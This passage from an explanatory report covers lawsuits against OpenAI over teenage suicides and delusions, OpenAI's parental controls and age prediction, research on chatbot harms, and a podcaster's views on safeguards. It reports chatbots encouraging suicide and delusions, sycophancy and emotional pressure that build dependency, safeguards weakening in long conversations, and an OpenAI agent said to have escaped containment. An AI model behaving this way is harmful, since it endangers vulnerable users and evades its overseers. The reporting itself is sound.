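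There is little evidence about how well the controls work. Researchers from a watchdog group tested ChatGPT by posing as 13-year-olds before the controls existed, so their results provide only a baseline. OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" in February 2026 but did not give the number of linked accounts or alerts. Judging the controls would also require the share of alerts that were false and an estimate of how many crises the software missed.

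The controls could also help the Raines in court. The Raines sued in state court, so the federal rule against using later improvements as proof of a defect doesn't apply. California's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's similar rule doesn't apply to strict liability. The Raines may be able to argue that controls OpenAI released a month after they sued were feasible a year earlier.

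### Age prediction

Linked accounts protect only teenagers whose parents take part. Age prediction is meant to protect the others by estimating from users' behaviour whether they are under 18. Altman announced it on 16 September 2025, along with more freedom for adults, including flirtatious conversation. AI Explained's *ChatGPT Will Guess your Age, Flirt if Asked* (2025), an episode of another AI podcast, pointed out how much users would have to trust OpenAI, which would judge their age from their chats and might call the police if they seemed to be in danger. Three weeks earlier, the company had said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

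When the age-prediction system is unsure, OpenAI's policy is to treat the user as a minor until they prove otherwise, which is safer for a suicidal teenager than assuming the user is an adult. Age prediction can apply the stricter content rules without anyone's cooperation, but unlike a parental link, it doesn't give OpenAI a parent to alert.

### Later suits and the state of the case

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported claims that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental-health problems. If the plaintiffs can prove there were none, OpenAI will find it harder to blame an existing illness, as it has in Adam's case. One plaintiff was Jacob Irwin, the Wisconsin man with the theory of faster-than-light travel. Another suit concerned a 17-year-old named Lacey. Lacey and Adam were the only minors in the first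 group of eight cases, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

In early February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits, including the Raines'. One judge in San Francisco would manage them before trial so that OpenAI would not face the same disputes over evidence in several counties. The cases remain separate, and each family may still have to prove what happened to its own relative after a ruling on shared legal questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes all 12 as wrongful-death suits, but Irwin is alive. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) more accurately describes them as claims of psychological harm to the plaintiffs or their relatives.

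Murphy also paused the cases until the court assigned a trial judge. The Raines had filed first and OpenAI had already answered their complaint, so the delay could hurt them most. But they may benefit from the other families' evidence, since similar failures in several sets of logs would make it harder for OpenAI to treat Adam's conversations as an isolated case.

In June 2026, CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covered another suit, from a mother who blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death. Florida sued OpenAI the same month, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, including to parents. On this theory, a company can be liable for advertising a safeguard as stronger than it is. The states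 also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to build dependency, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

The advocacy group Tech Justice Law, which represents the Raines alongside Edelson's firm, filed four more private suits with other lawyers on the same day the eight states sued. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old. Tech Justice Law (2026) quotes a parent who blames the loss of a child on OpenAI's freedom to talk to minors. A separate proposed class action, filed in federal court a day earlier, is about children's data.

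The Raines have since replaced their original complaint with the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, which keeps the product-liability and negligence claims. In October 2026, their case was still part of the San Francisco proceeding, which Tech Justice Law expected its four new suits to join.

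## How Whittemore frames harm to young users

Whittemore's general views on chatbots and their users come mostly from episodes about AI as a whole, in which teenagers are at most one of several concerns. He discussed the bonds people form with software in an August 2025 episode on AI that seems conscious and an October 2025 episode on OpenAI's plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. In an August 2026 episode about an AI agent that had escaped containment, he argued for a principle about safeguards that is also relevant to the lawsuits.

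### Attachment and explicit content

Whittemore based the August 2025 episode, *The Problem of AI That Seems Alive*, on an essay by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. Suleyman warned that as AI systems gain memory, a personality and the appearance of inner experience, people may start treating them as conscious. He argued that this illusion matters more than whether any system is conscious, and that the industry may need to change its norms now. Whittemore spent 23 minutes on the argument, but his show note doesn't make clear how far he agreed with it.

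The families also blame memory and a humanlike manner, among other features, but Suleyman's account doesn't quite fit their cases, because a teenager can know that a character is software and still come to depend on it. Character.AI displayed a notice that everything its characters said was fiction, and Setzer still became deeply attached to one. A clearer reminder might correct a false belief without weakening the attachment.

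Whittemore titled his October episode of The AI Daily Brief *The Problem with ChatGPT Erotica* (2025). It followed Altman's announcement that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. An automated summary of the episode includes several posts by the investor Mark Cuban, who predicted that parents and schools would avoid ChatGPT. Cuban was less worried about pornography, which is everywhere, than about what might develop between a chatbot and "some kid who used their older sibling's login." Fortune (2025) also reported his concern that children would form emotional relationships with AI without their parents' knowledge.

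The same summary contains an unattributed remark that the real issue is a new kind of relationship that nobody understands yet. This may be Whittemore's own opinion, or he may have been reading out someone else's post, as he does in some episodes. If a recording confirmed that the remark was his, it would be the clearest statement of his position.

If attachment is the main harm, a filter for sexual content won't prevent it. The most damaging messages in the Raines' complaint are affectionate and secretive, not erotic. Altman also promised a ChatGPT that "behaves more like what people liked about 4o", the model whose manner the Raines blame for their son's dependence. So the plan could have brought back that manner for adults even if nobody asked for erotica. OpenAI later postponed the adult mode because it had more pressing priorities, according to AInauten's *OpenAI delays ‘adult mode’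 for ChatGPT*.

### Safeguards from observed problems

Whittemore's *How We Deal With Rogue AI*, from 27 August 2026, was about an OpenAI agent's escape and the resulting incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He argued that effective safeguards must develop from observed problems rather than imagined futures. He was discussing agents, so applying the principle to teenagers and chatbots is an inference he might not accept.

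OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports the principle, because single-question tests had not revealed how the model's safeguards weaken in long conversations. Imagining dangers for longer before the launch might only have produced more tests that missed this problem.

But learning from observed problems means somebody may be harmed first. Character.AI introduced its crisis-line message eight months after Setzer died and eleven months after Juliana Peralta did. OpenAI released its parental controls more than five months after Adam died.

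It is also unclear how much proof a problem needs to count as "observed". No court has decided whether chatbots caused these deaths, so a company that waited for a ruling that they did would still have no reason to act.

An earlier warning came in February 2023, when Italy's data-protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited the lack of an age check and risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Setzer started using Character.AI two months later. If companies have to learn from each other's problems as well as their own, the risk to minors was no longer imaginary by then.

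The principle is easier to defend if companies look for problems less serious than a death. They can search for conversations in which a safeguard failed, much as airlines study near misses. The conversations are private, so outsiders depend on the company to look and to report what it finds. The FTC's orders could supply some of that information.

### What the evidence can show about cause

In August 2025 Whittemore criticised a widely quoted MIT study claiming that 95% of companies' AI pilots were failing. He objected that it relied on just 52 interviews and 150 survey responses, and that people were misreading the results. Figures about teenagers and chatbots deserve the same scrutiny.

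The best-known figure comes from Common Sense Media. Torney (2025), who works for the group, told the Senate in September 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions and over half used them regularly. The research organisation NORC had surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 that spring. It defined companions as digital friends or characters designed for conversations that feel personal, and told respondents to leave out tools such as homework helpers. The 52% counted as regular users used companions at least a few times a month.

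This is a reasonable sample for estimating how many teenagers have tried a companion. The definition of a companion is less clear, because a teenager who chats idly with ChatGPT could answer either way. Torney presented the figure as part of a "crisis", but it doesn't measure harm. In the same survey, about a third of users found conversations with AI at least as satisfying as those with friends, but 80% spent more time with friends than with AI. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether companions draw teenagers away from people or whether lonely teenagers seek out companions.

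Aura, which sells online-safety software, collected data from the devices of 3,000 teenagers and surveyed families. OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025) reported Aura's finding that 42% of adolescents who use chatbots use them for companionship, and that some conversations involved violent or sexual role-play. Device data don't depend on what teenagers remember or are willing to admit. But families who install safety software may be more worried than most, and Aura benefits if other parents worry too.

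In a survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 by Ryan McBain and other researchers, about 13.1% had used generative AI for mental-health advice. Of those, about 93% found it helpful. Brookings, a policy institute, cited the survey on its TechTank podcast. The result is some evidence of benefit, especially for people who can't get an appointment with a therapist. But chatbots' sycophancy makes these ratings hard to interpret, because advice that merely agrees with a distressed person can also feel helpful.

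In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that each week 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company did not say how many were minors. The figure does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since many people have such thoughts anyway. In a 2023 government survey, about one in five American high-school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. But the estimate does show how often ChatGPT's safeguards are needed, and that even a low failure rate would affect many people.

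Experiments are better at isolating causes. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot conversation, by text or voice, for four weeks. The assigned conditions had mixed effects. Conversations on personal topics, for example, slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Participants who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent at the end, but they had chosen how much to use it, so the experiment can't show that heavy use caused their loneliness.

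Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not Character.AI's co-founder Daniel De Freitas) and his colleagues found in experiments that talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person. The comparison makes a causal effect plausible, but the researchers measured it over minutes or days. A companion that comforts people in the short term might still leave them more isolated after a year.

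Both teams studied adults. Researchers could not ethically expose suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might encourage suicide, so direct evidence on the worst alleged harm will always be limited. But they could ask a randomly chosen half of a group of teenagers to stop using AI companions for a month, then compare the two halves' moods and friendships.

Most evidence on "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop or worsen during chatbot use, comes from individual cases. The term has no settled meaning, and Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) quotes a warning that without one "we can't even begin to understand what's happening." The case report *You’re Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief.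 She had also slept too little and was taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication but came back three months later. By then she had stopped the medication and restarted the stimulants, and she was still using chatbots heavily, so the relapse can't show which of these was responsible. The logs are good evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but they can't show how often this happens or whether she would have become ill without the chatbot.

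The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, has a podcast episode with Zak Stein, who studied transcripts from dozens of cases. The group sees these cases as signs of an "attachment economy" that exploits users' need for connection. Dozens of transcripts can reveal a recurring pattern better than a single case can, but Stein studied people who had come to harm. Without similar transcripts from people who were fine, it is hard to know which features of the conversations were dangerous.

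### Who should be responsible

In October 2026, Whittemore listed the five debates he thought were shaping AI. One was about who should regulate it, and none was specifically about young users. The AI Daily Brief spent about three minutes on government oversight and self-regulation. The list was for a business audience and isn't a ranking of moral importance, but it suggests that he considers regulation mainly as a question about the industry as a whole, while the people arguing over teenagers disagree about more specific duties.

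The families' lawyers put responsibility on the companies. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, told Financial Times' *FT Tech Tonic* that he felt he had to "hold this company accountable." The best argument for this is that the company decides how the chatbot behaves and can examine its conversations, while a parent may see only a child typing on a phone. A speaker in Issues in Science and Technology's *Making AI Chatbots Safer* said that companies design chatbots to maximise engagement, which works against their safety features. De Freitas's research supports this for some apps. His team found that companion apps responded with guilt, pleas or other emotional pressure to more than a third of the farewells it examined.

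Child-safety groups want stricter rules for minors. Torney argued that teenagers are especially vulnerable to constant affirmation because their developing brains seek approval from peers. At an event on a proposal by the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein, the host from Brookings (2026) said that learning depends on trusting relationships and on being able to take feedback, and that a chatbot which always agrees gives a child little practice at either. These are good reasons to protect teenagers more than adults, but they don't establish that every 17-year-old needs the same rule as a 13-year-old.

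The companies accept separate rules for minors but resist extending them to everyone. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports Altman's defence of allowing adults more freedom. OpenAI argues that rules written for the most vulnerable users make ChatGPT worse for the many who are not at risk. *OpenAI and Meta say they’re fixing AI chatbots* (O’Brien) reports that both companies promised to change how their chatbots respond to teenagers who show signs of distress. Rules that apply only to minors do not protect a vulnerable adult such as Jacob Irwin.

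A September 2025 podcast from Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, emphasised media literacy and parental guidance. A parent who knows a child well may notice changes that no software would, and can set limits that suit that child. But parental guidance can't be the main protection for children whose parents are absent or overworked.

Civil-liberties critics object to the age checks that most rules for minors require, because the checks reduce adults' privacy too. People who want to discuss their sexuality or an abusive partner have good reason to stay anonymous, and some may stop asking for help if they can't. FIRE discussed the Garcia case in the same podcast episode as *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites in June 2025. The court reasoned that a state may keep such material from minors and may therefore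 ask visitors to prove their age. Most conversations with a companion aren't pornographic, so the decision gives weaker support for checking the age of everyone who wants to talk to one.

Some safeguards avoid this dispute because they don't depend on age. A chatbot can refuse to discuss suicide methods with anyone, and a company can stop its characters from claiming to be real people or pressuring users to stay. Adults would lose little from these changes, and a teenager on an older sibling's account would get the same protection. Age checks are harder to avoid for a rule like Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat, because many adults use open-ended chat without harm.
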